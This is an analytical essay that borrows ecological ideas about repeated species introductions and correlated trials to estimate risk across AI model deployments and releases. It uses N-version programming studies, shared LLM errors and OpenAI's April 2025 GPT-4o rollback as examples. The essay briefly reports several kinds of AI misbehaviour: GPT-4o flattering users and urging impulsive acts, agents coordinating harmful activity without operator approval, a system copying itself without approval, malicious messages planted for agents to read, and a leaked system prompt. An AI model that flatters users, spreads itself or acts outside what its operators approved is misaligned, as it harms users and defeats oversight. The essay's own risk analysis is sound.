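Blackburn and colleagues agree with Moulton and Cropper that repeated introductions of one species, or repeated introductions to one location, may not be independent. Liang, Walther and Shieh (2017), in *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds*, give an idea of how strongly a species' results are correlated across countries. They studied 283 alien bird species that people had brought to Taiwan, mostly as pets. Of these, 95 escaped into the wild and 36 went on to breed there. They counted a species as established once a single brood had left the nest, an easier test than a self-sustaining population.

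Of the 39 escaped species that had already invaded at least two countries, 59.0% established in Taiwan, compared with 23.2% of the other 56. If a species' history were unrelated to its prospects in Taiwan, both groups should have established at roughly the overall rate of 38%. Species with any record of invasion were also more likely to escape. Two-thirds of them did, compared with about a fifth of those without one.

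The gap would probably be smaller for a new set of birds, because the computer chose two countries as the dividing line for how well that line separated these 95 species. The gap could also come from the number of escapes rather than the birds' biology, since popular cage birds have more chances to escape in every country that imports them. Liang and colleagues had no count of how many individuals of each species escaped.

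A model that has caused trouble at two companies is more likely to cause trouble at a third, perhaps because of its weights or perhaps because customers tend to give it the same risky kind of job. Either way, a forecaster can't treat the deployment at the third company as an entirely new trial, even though what happened at the first two has no physical effect on it.

### Twenty beetles in one to five batches

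In historical records, the number of releases is hard to separate from the number of individuals in each, because species released more often usually arrived in larger total numbers too. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, solved this problem by keeping the total fixed. They introduced a total of 20 red flour beetles into each of 842 small plastic boxes, each holding two tablespoons of flour. Some boxes got all 20 beetles at once. Others got 10 in each of the first two generations, 5 in each of the first four, or 4 in each of the first five.

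The beetles came from a colony that lived on wheat flour, where a population more than triples each generation. The researchers deliberately filled the boxes with a poorer food, mostly corn flour, on which they expected growth of only about 20% per generation. The recipe stayed the same in half of the boxes and changed at random every generation in the other half, where the expected change in numbers ranged from a 12% fall to a 33% rise.

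After seven generations, about 98% of the populations founded with five batches of 4 beetles had survived, compared with about 80% for both one batch of 20 and two batches of 10. Survival with four batches of 5 was in between. Changing the flour had no detectable effect on survival, but populations grew larger where the flour stayed the same.

To see why splitting the beetles might help, suppose first that each of the 20 beetles has an independent 20% chance of founding a lasting line. The introduction fails only if all 20 fail, which has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%, whether they arrive together or in five batches of 4. Now suppose that each batch also has an independent 50% chance of being wiped out by a disaster on arrival. A single batch of 20 then succeeds about 49% of the time. A batch of 4 succeeds only about 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five such batches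 succeeds is about 83%, because a single disaster can no longer kill all 20 beetles.

Later batches also replaced populations that had died out. Of the 602 boxes that received more than one batch, 104 lost all their beetles at least once before new arrivals restarted the population. In one box this happened three times. The restarts didn't fully make up for the loss, since 82.1% of these populations survived to the seventh generation, compared with 92.4% of the others.

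Crowding may also have hurt the large batch. Flour beetles eat their own species' eggs, and Koontz and colleagues estimated that a box could support only about 14 beetles in the long run, fewer than the 20 introduced at once.

However, the 98% and 80% figures are not quite a fair comparison. By the seventh generation, the single-batch populations had received no new beetles since the start, while the five-batch populations had received some only three generations earlier. Koontz and colleagues counted any living population as established, but establishment usually means surviving without further introductions, so they also checked each population three generations after its last batch. At that point, 99% of the five-batch populations and 92% of the two-batch ones were alive, and the single-batch populations were not statistically distinguishable from the five-batch ones. The experiment shows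 that repeated introductions keep a population alive, but it is weaker evidence that they make it better able to survive on its own.

The researchers also simulated 500,000 populations for each treatment. More batches also did better in the simulations after seven generations, but fewer, larger batches did better when the time since the last batch was equal. The real beetles generally survived more often than the simulated ones. Koontz and colleagues suspect that the real populations adapted to corn flour, which the simulated ones could not.

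### When small groups do worse

In many species, small groups grow more slowly per head than larger ones, or shrink. Ecologists call this the Allee effect. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on bird invasions, describes it as reduced population growth at low densities. One cause is that individuals in sparse populations have trouble finding mates.

A strong Allee effect reverses the advantage of splitting. In the example with disasters, suppose also that any group smaller than ten dies out before the next one arrives. Five batches of 4 now have no chance of success, while one batch of 20 still succeeds 49% of the time. Koontz and colleagues cite simulations by Drolet and Locke in which several small introductions did better without an Allee effect, and fewer large ones did better with one.

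Experiments on other animals also gave conflicting results. When Sinclair and Arnott divided the same total number of small shrimp-like animals in different ways, a single large introduction produced bigger populations that survived more often. In a field experiment, Memmott and colleagues released a sap-sucking insect to control a weed and found that the size of each release predicted success better than the number of releases. But their largest releases also had the highest total numbers, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of release size from that of total number. Drake and colleagues found that water fleas' chance of establishing depended only on the total number introduced. But Drake's team stopped adding fleas once a population had died out, which removed one of the main benefits of repeated introductions. With Pacific oysters, repeated small introductions led to 65% more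 oysters than one large introduction did.

So no fixed number of small introductions is equivalent to one large one. The number depends on whether members of a group mainly share dangers, compete with each other or help each other.

AI agents may differ in the same way. A single copy may be enough to leak a customer database, so a larger group mainly provides more chances for a leak. But a population of agents that has to pay for its own computing might need many copies to keep going, so the size of the group may decide whether it can succeed at all.

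### One clone in many countries

Most animals differ genetically even within one species, which limits their usefulness as a comparison for copies of a model. The marbled crayfish, a freshwater species that reproduces without males, is a much closer match because its young are genetic copies of their mother. Maiakovska, Andriantsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*, report that all known marbled crayfish probably descend from an aquarium population founded in 1995. Animals from ten wild European populations differed from the oldest aquarium line at only about 6,000 of some 3.5 billion positions in the genome.

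People bought the crayfish as pets, and some owners let them go. *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017*, a 2024 paper on the animal's arrival in Spain, lists 17 countries where it has become established and four others, Denmark, Estonia, Canada and China, where it lived in the wild but had not yet become established. If each country counts as one introduction, the success rate is 81%, although the list omits any country where all the released crayfish died unnoticed. If the whole clone counts as one introduction, there has been one success in one trial. If each release counts separately, the rate is unknown but must be below 100%. Maiakovska and colleagues followed up reports from across Europe and confirmed 15 lasting populations in nine countries, but found that other reports were of animals that had appeared only briefly.

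Genetically identical crayfish can fare differently even in places where they all survive. Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar*, compared five populations on the island. The clone had colonised about 100,000 square kilometres there within roughly twelve years. They found it in a coastal pond, a polluted city lake and a rice field that thermal water kept at 37°C. Two people could catch 154 animals an hour in one river and fewer than 20 in another, and the crayfish in the first river were larger. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness* suggests that chemical marks on the DNA that alter gene activity help the animals adjust to different surroundings. Andriantsoa and colleagues consider this plausible but unproven.

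The crayfish also needs no mate, so one animal can found a population and the most familiar cause of the Allee effect doesn't apply. Maiakovska and colleagues estimated that one nine-hectare German lake held 192,000 of them, with a standard error of 67,000. If that population began when somebody emptied an aquarium into the lake, there was one introduction event with perhaps a handful of introduced individuals, and all the others were born in the lake.

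### Counting a million copies

Ecologists would count introduction events separately from the number of copies introduced. If one company starts a million copies of a model at once, within one set of permissions and safeguards, that is one event with a million individuals. If a thousand companies start a thousand copies each, there are a thousand events. The propagule pressure, or total number introduced, is a million in both cases.

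Copies must also be started by people to count as introduced. If a system launches further copies of itself without anyone's approval, those copies are like the crayfish born in the lake, and they belong in a measure of growth or establishment. Adding them to the denominator would make a system that spreads quickly look safer per trial.

A thousand introduction events are not necessarily a thousand independent trials. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, which all its copies would share. If present, the flaw has a separate 1% chance of causing harm in each of a thousand environments; otherwise, no harm occurs. The average chance of harm is then 0.1% per environment. Someone who treated the environments as independent would calculate a 63% chance of at least one harmful outcome, but the true figure is just under 10%. The expected number of harmful outcomes is one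 in both calculations.

Adding another thousand environments would raise the mistaken estimate to 86% but leave the true chance at about 10%. After the first few hundred environments, almost all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the model has the flaw, so further deployments affect the amount of harm more than the chance of any harm. If the flaw were certain to be present and only the environments varied, the thousand environments would count as a thousand trials, as long as the conditions in each were independent of those in the others.

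That last condition is harder to meet for software than for crayfish. Two lakes in different countries are largely unconnected, but two companies may rely on the same cloud provider, and their agents may be able to exchange messages. A developer can also change every copy of a hosted model overnight, which can fix or introduce a flaw in all of them.

Releasing a second model would do more to raise the chance of harm than doubling the deployments of the first. If the second model also had a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw and were used as widely, the chance of at least one harmful outcome would rise from about 10% to about 19%. But this calculation treats the two models' flaws as unrelated, which may be wrong if their developers used similar data and methods.

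## Experiments on whether separately built systems fail independently

Two AI developers can share no code and still produce models that fail in the same situations. Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 10,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million, provided that they fail independently. That prospect attracted the designers of safety-critical systems. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if two programs disagreed.

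### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, computing 241 yes-or-no results in the process. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove mistakes they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

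The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate (p₁ to p₂₇) to calculate how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance. The probability that no version fails is P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). They calculated P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, in a similar way, so the chance that at least two fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. For a million inputs, this comes to about 127 coincident failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

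Some pairs' failures overlapped far more than these totals suggest. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 of those failures happened when the first version failed too.

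The experiment drew years of criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They objected that the programs were casual classroom work, the testing was inadequate, the problem was too small to allow different solutions, and the rules for keeping programmers apart were too loose. They also said their own experiment at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a better record than any published for a UCLA experiment. They had used the same isolation rules as UCLA, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA team counted identical faults but did not test whether versions failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are different.

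The reply is convincing on those points, though using students was a limitation of all these experiments. The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led study that also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. It used 20 versions written at four universities with methods close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to make 69 attempts at the same specification, and 48 of the programs passed the screening. At least two of those 48 failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle that passes through three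 points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Among the 158 pairs of programs that came from different agent systems and in which both programs failed at least once, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average and groups of three failed 131 times, a reduction of about two-thirds. But if the versions had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about 0.3 times on average, a reduction of more than 99.9%.

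### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why programmers who never meet can write programs that fail on the same inputs. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, both of their programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across inputs. If failures were independent, it would be the square of the average θ. The difference is the variance of θ, so programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

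Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence predicts. The gap can be much wider when a few inputs are very hard. For example, if every program handles 98% of inputs correctly but half of all programs fail on each of the rest, the average failure rate is 1%. Independence then predicts that two programs will both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as many.

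This means that high reliability takes many more programs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that each fail on one input in 5,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. If some inputs were harder than others, to a degree they considered realistic, it would take seventeen programs to reach the same reliability.

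Recruiting programmers who had less in common would not have prevented the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment at two universities, because the difficulty was in the task. Introductions of alien birds fail in a similar way, since a harsh location can prevent many unrelated species from establishing.

### What correlated trials are worth

The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all succeed or fail together. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a group is all the programs run on one input, and ρ is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. ρ is 0.04 for the two coins and about 0.5 for the programs with a few very hard inputs.

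Correlated trials reveal less about the average failure rate than independent ones do. In n independent trials, the observed share of failures has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of trials has a correlation of ρ, the variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large, because each trial partly repeats the others. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

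effective number of trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between trials is ρ = 0.5, ten trials are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2. The effective number of independent trials cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many trials there are.

### Wrong answers that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. One, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had results for 349 models on 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both answered wrongly and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% if the models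 had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Helm, it was 60%, compared with 33%.

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, the only one where Kim and colleagues could measure it. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models did, after allowing for a shared developer. If that pattern continues, separately built models will become less independent as they improve. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

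Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were unsuited to the job.

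The leaderboard figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because they use random choice as the baseline even though some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They then measured how differently 38 models construct their responses to unrelated prompts. Pairs that differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for their differences made about a tenth fewer errors under majority vote than groups of similar ability, so diversity removed only a small part of the problem in these experiments.

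ρ depends on whether models fail on the same questions, not on whether they give the same wrong answer when they do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap in failures with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

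Other 2026 measurements vary widely:

- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight models that judged which of two responses was better. They were worth 3.5 independent judges.
- Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' verdicts on true and false claims from their internal activity. The errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, so most of the correlation remained when the family changed.
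- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that is equally true of the humans.

### Repeated runs of one model

Copies of one model have more in common than models from different companies, but they can still act differently on the same task because a language model usually picks each word partly at random.

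In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, four AI agents each attempted the same tasks three times. The intraclass correlation of their results was 0.45 for a GPT agent, 0.55 for Claude, 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet that attempted 87 tasks repeatedly. Chance still affected that agent's results, as it passed 24 of the tasks at least once but only 12 every time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports 0.30 to 0.77 across models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, and 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that require searching several documents.

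Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open-weight models to judge the same answers ten times each. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between a model's runs (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs.

These correlations are mostly higher than those between different models, as expected if shared weights matter, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different tasks. Task difficulty also accounts for part of each correlation. DeepSeek and Gemini failed most of the *Unsatz* tasks every time, and runs will all fail a task that is too hard for any current model, whether or not they share weights.

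### Four sources of correlation

**Shared inputs** can link the failures of any systems that face the same task, as Eckhardt and Lee showed. The wording of an instruction is one such input. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers by the same model to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. After subtracting the average error for each question, the remaining errors still correlated at up to 0.65, because some batches of answers used different versions of the prompt. After also subtracting the average for each batch, the correlation fell to nearly zero. A company that gives all its agents the same instructions creates a similar link between their errors, and so does an attacker who posts a malicious message where thousands of agents will read it.

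**Shared weights** can make copies' failures correlated even when the copies work on separately chosen tasks, but only while the forecaster is unsure how often the model fails, as in the earlier example of a model with a 10% chance of a dangerous flaw. So ρ may be near zero for a familiar model in ordinary use and high for an unreleased one. Traits inherited from a base model can correlate the failures of its fine-tuned variants in the same way.

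**Shared training data** could explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, since developers train on much of the same public text. Its effect is hard to separate from that of shared inputs, because Knight and Leveson's students also made the same mistakes without any training data in the modern sense. Kohli tried to separate the two by simulating nine independent judges that found the same questions hard. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, but the real panel's was right only 72% of the time. Shared difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale of difficulty. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about the answer, and a question that is easy for people may be hard for every model.

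**Communication** differs from the other sources of correlation because one system's failure can directly cause another's. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved. Experiments in which each copy works alone cannot detect this kind of correlation, so an estimate of ρ from repeated benchmark runs may be far too low for agents that can exchange messages.

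The measured values of ρ also concern wrong answers and failed tasks. The value for rare, serious harms could be higher or lower.

### A thousand copies with a 1% chance of failure

The effective number of trials describes how precisely a set of trials measures an average. It doesn't give the chance that at least one copy fails, which requires a model of how failures are distributed. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which Zhang and Martinez use for repeated runs. Each group of copies has its own failure probability, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and the copies in the group then fail independently with that probability. The distribution has an average of p, and its two parameters are:

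α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For 1,000 copies with p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, α is 0.01 and β is 0.99. The first copy avoids failure with probability 0.99. If it does, the second avoids failure with probability 1.99/2, or 99.5%, and if both do, the third avoids failure with probability 2.99/3, or 99.7%. The probability rises because each copy that avoids failure makes it more likely that the group has a low failure rate. Multiplying all 1,000 probabilities gives a 92.8% chance of no failures and a 7.2% chance of at least one.

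Under independence, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N gives a 99.996% chance of at least one failure. With ρ = 0.5, that chance is 7.2%. The expected number of failures is 10 either way, so with ρ = 0.5 an average of about 140 copies fail together when any fail.

| ρ | Effective number of trials | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99.996% | 10 |
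| 0.01 | 91 | 91% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 35% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.2% | about 140 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.8% | about 560 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice between two copies, but it reduces a thousand trials to the equivalent of 91.

A higher correlation ρ between failures lowers the risk if a single failure would be a disaster, such as the leak of a dangerous secret, and raises it if society can absorb ten separate failures but not hundreds at once. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that more than half of the thousand copies fail is about 0.7%, compared with practically zero if they fail independently.

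The chance of at least one failure also depends on how failures are distributed, so a forecaster who has measured only the average failure rate p and the correlation ρ still has to guess that distribution. In the earlier example, half of all programs failed on 2% of inputs and none failed on the rest, which also gives a p of 1% and a ρ of about 0.5. If a thousand such programs all received one random input, there would be a 2% chance that at least one would fail, and in that case about 500 would. The beta-binomial figure of 7.2% is higher because that model also allows for groups with a small but nonzero failure rate.

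### What a record without failures proves

Correlation also weakens the evidence from a good safety record. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence after n trials without a failure, which is about 3/n for large n. This upper limit is about 0.3% after a thousand independent trials and about three in a billion after a billion.

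If a billion copies either all fail or all succeed together, n is 1. The equation becomes 1 − p = 0.05, and the bound is 95%. The beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5 falls between this case and full independence. If none of the billion copies fails, the model's upper bound on the average failure rate is about 14%.

These bounds apply to a new draw, such as the next model or the same model under changed conditions. If a billion copies must all have the same outcome and have proved harmless, another copy in the same conditions will be harmless too, but their record is very weak evidence about whatever replaces them.

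Aviation engineers have faced a similar limit. Regulators interpret the standard for critical aircraft systems as no more than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. N-version programming could avoid that much testing if the programs failed independently, because three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would then rarely fail together. But Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates either, so an engineer who relies on this method still depends on a claim that can't be tested.

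An AI developer who has released five models without a serious incident has at most five release-level trials, however many copies ran. If those trials were independent, the record would imply a risk per release below about 45%. Flaws that carry over from one release to the next would make even that bound too low.

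## Counting model releases: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In principle, anyone can count a developer's releases from its own announcements. OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, are an example of such a count that includes a failed release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model, but began to undo the change within four days because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

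The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. The model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

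OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this signal, combined with fresher data and changes to memory, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

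The update did well on fixed sets of test questions and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and liked it. No test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

### One update, 500 million users

One of GPT-4o's five or six updates was faulty. OpenAI mentions five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024, but its *Model Release Notes* have six dated update entries up to 25 April 2025. Adding the original launch and a version trained in October 2024 to work with canvas, a writing and coding tool, makes eight releases. The failure rate per release is therefore between 12.5% (one in eight) and 20% (one in five).

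ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's two accounts of the update omit how many of them used the faulty version and how many were harmed, so we can't calculate a rate per user from them.

If each conversation counts as one introduction, even the number of introductions has to be guessed. By mid-2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, and people were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At the same rate per user, 500 million people would have sent about seven billion messages in the four days from Friday to Monday. Some of those went to other models, and a conversation usually contains several messages. If one message in a million had led to serious harm, a single faulty release would have accounted for about 7,000 harmful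 messages.

### One cause, one decision and one remedy

The release is the natural unit here because one training process produced the sycophantic model, OpenAI made one decision to ship it to millions of users, and one rollback removed it for all of them. A smaller unit, such as a single training change, would have missed the problem, since each change had looked beneficial by itself.

The cause may have been more complicated than that. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published what he said were GPT-4o's system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". But OpenAI had changed the prompt as an emergency fix, so the change doesn't prove that the old wording contributed to the problem. Even if it did, users received the prompt and the weights as one product.

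The March version that OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation. If so, the April update made an existing fault worse, and a stricter observer might count two faulty updates out of six. The fault would then lie partly in the GPT-4o lineage as a whole.

### The release as a species

Ecologists count species because they can list the species in a region and often date each one's first arrival, and because members of a species share traits. Releases have similar advantages. OpenAI keeps a public list of changes, the rollout of the April version had a date, and every copy of that version had the same weights.

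None of these holds perfectly. The arrival date is about as uncertain as that of an animal that escapes before its planned release, because some users had the new version earlier in A/B tests. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful of them on users. People were more likely to return daily to the winner, known internally as HH. OpenAI's release notes also have gaps. As of August 2026, they have no entry for the launch of GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2, although they record the retirement of GPT-5.1 and several changes to GPT-5.2.

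An update also resembles a new population of a species more than a new species. The weed-control catalogue gives a beetle a second entry if it comes from a different source. By that rule, each GPT-4o update is a trial, and the failure rate is 17%. Treating GPT-4o as a whole as the species also fits the analogy, but gives one failed trial and a failure rate of 100%.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to remedies, because OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day and no one can do that with the Everglades pythons. The update caused harm without becoming established, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often an AI system would sustain itself.

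### Which changes count

A workable rule is to count every change a developer makes to a model's weights or default behaviour for a whole group of users, announced or not. The April update was nearly silent, because OpenAI expected it to be subtle and didn't promote it. A month earlier, the programmer Simon Willison had complained that the only release notes for another GPT-4o update were a single tweet, although the new version had just reached second place on a public leaderboard. Willison (2025) called it a new model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI told developers that it would regularly update the version behind one of its offerings, so some changes now arrive without a new name. Outsiders mostly hear about silent updates that cause trouble, which makes harmful updates look more common than they are, just as unrecorded failed introductions inflate invasion rates in ecology.

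System-prompt changes should count if the developer applies them to everyone and they alter the model's general behaviour. OpenAI gave one such change its own entry in January 2026, when a new prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A prompt that a customer writes for its own agents is part of the deployment environment. The emergency prompt of 27 April and the rollback shouldn't count, because they were responses to a failed trial. If every fix counted as a new trial, a developer could lower its failure rate by splitting a repair into many small steps.

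Accidental changes also count as introductions, because ecologists count species that arrive as stowaways. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking at its "Extended" setting, and it fixed this on 4 February.

Size tiers are harder to count. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a family of six models with a single safety report. By November 2026 the tiers no longer shared a version number, and OpenAI was offering GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol alongside GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Tiers with separately trained weights are best counted as separate releases, because one can have a flaw that another lacks, though their results are probably correlated. The overlap is extreme for o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025 as a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer. OpenAI referred readers to o3's safety report because the underlying model was the same. By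 the rule above o3-pro is a release, but it adds little to the evidence o3 had already provided about flaws in the weights.

A count of releases has to include withdrawn models, because dropping them would remove the releases that went wrong. GPT-4o's record up to April 2025 would then show no failures. OpenAI also withdrew a version of its small o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A count of releases omits models that a developer uses only internally, even though one of them was the main cause of an incident in July 2026.

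### How many releases there are in a year

The number of releases across the industry depends on who counts as a developer and what counts as a model. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship text and reasoning models from seven companies. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses one person's list of releases from ten companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its figures for "notable" models from the research group Epoch AI.

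| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagships from seven companies (Segreto) | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 by the end of June |
| Tracked releases from ten companies (Keenable) | about 21 | about 55 | about 85 | 55 by the end of July |
| Notable models (Stanford HAI) | 119 | 98 | 95 | – |

The first two counts rise steeply while the third falls. Part of the fall may be temporary, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. If each release independently carried a 1% risk of serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful release in 2025 would be 21% using the count in the first row and 62% using the count in the last.

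Including Chinese companies also greatly increases the count. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, counts 14 flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September, and at least 28 more from ten Chinese developers. Counting only releases that took the overall lead on Keenable's benchmark index reduces the 223 releases it plots to 27.

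Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as advancing the state of the art or having over a million monthly users. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* adds that when a model comes in several sizes, the organisation prefers to list in its database the one that used the most computing power, unless others are notable in their own right. This favours powerful models over cheap ones that may be more widely used. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs, so GPT-4o counts once, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one model because R1 is a further-trained V3. The April update would not appear in that count. Yet Epoch AI's website has a page for *GPT-4o (Jan 2025)*, with its own release date, so Epoch AI counts GPT-4o differently for different purposes.

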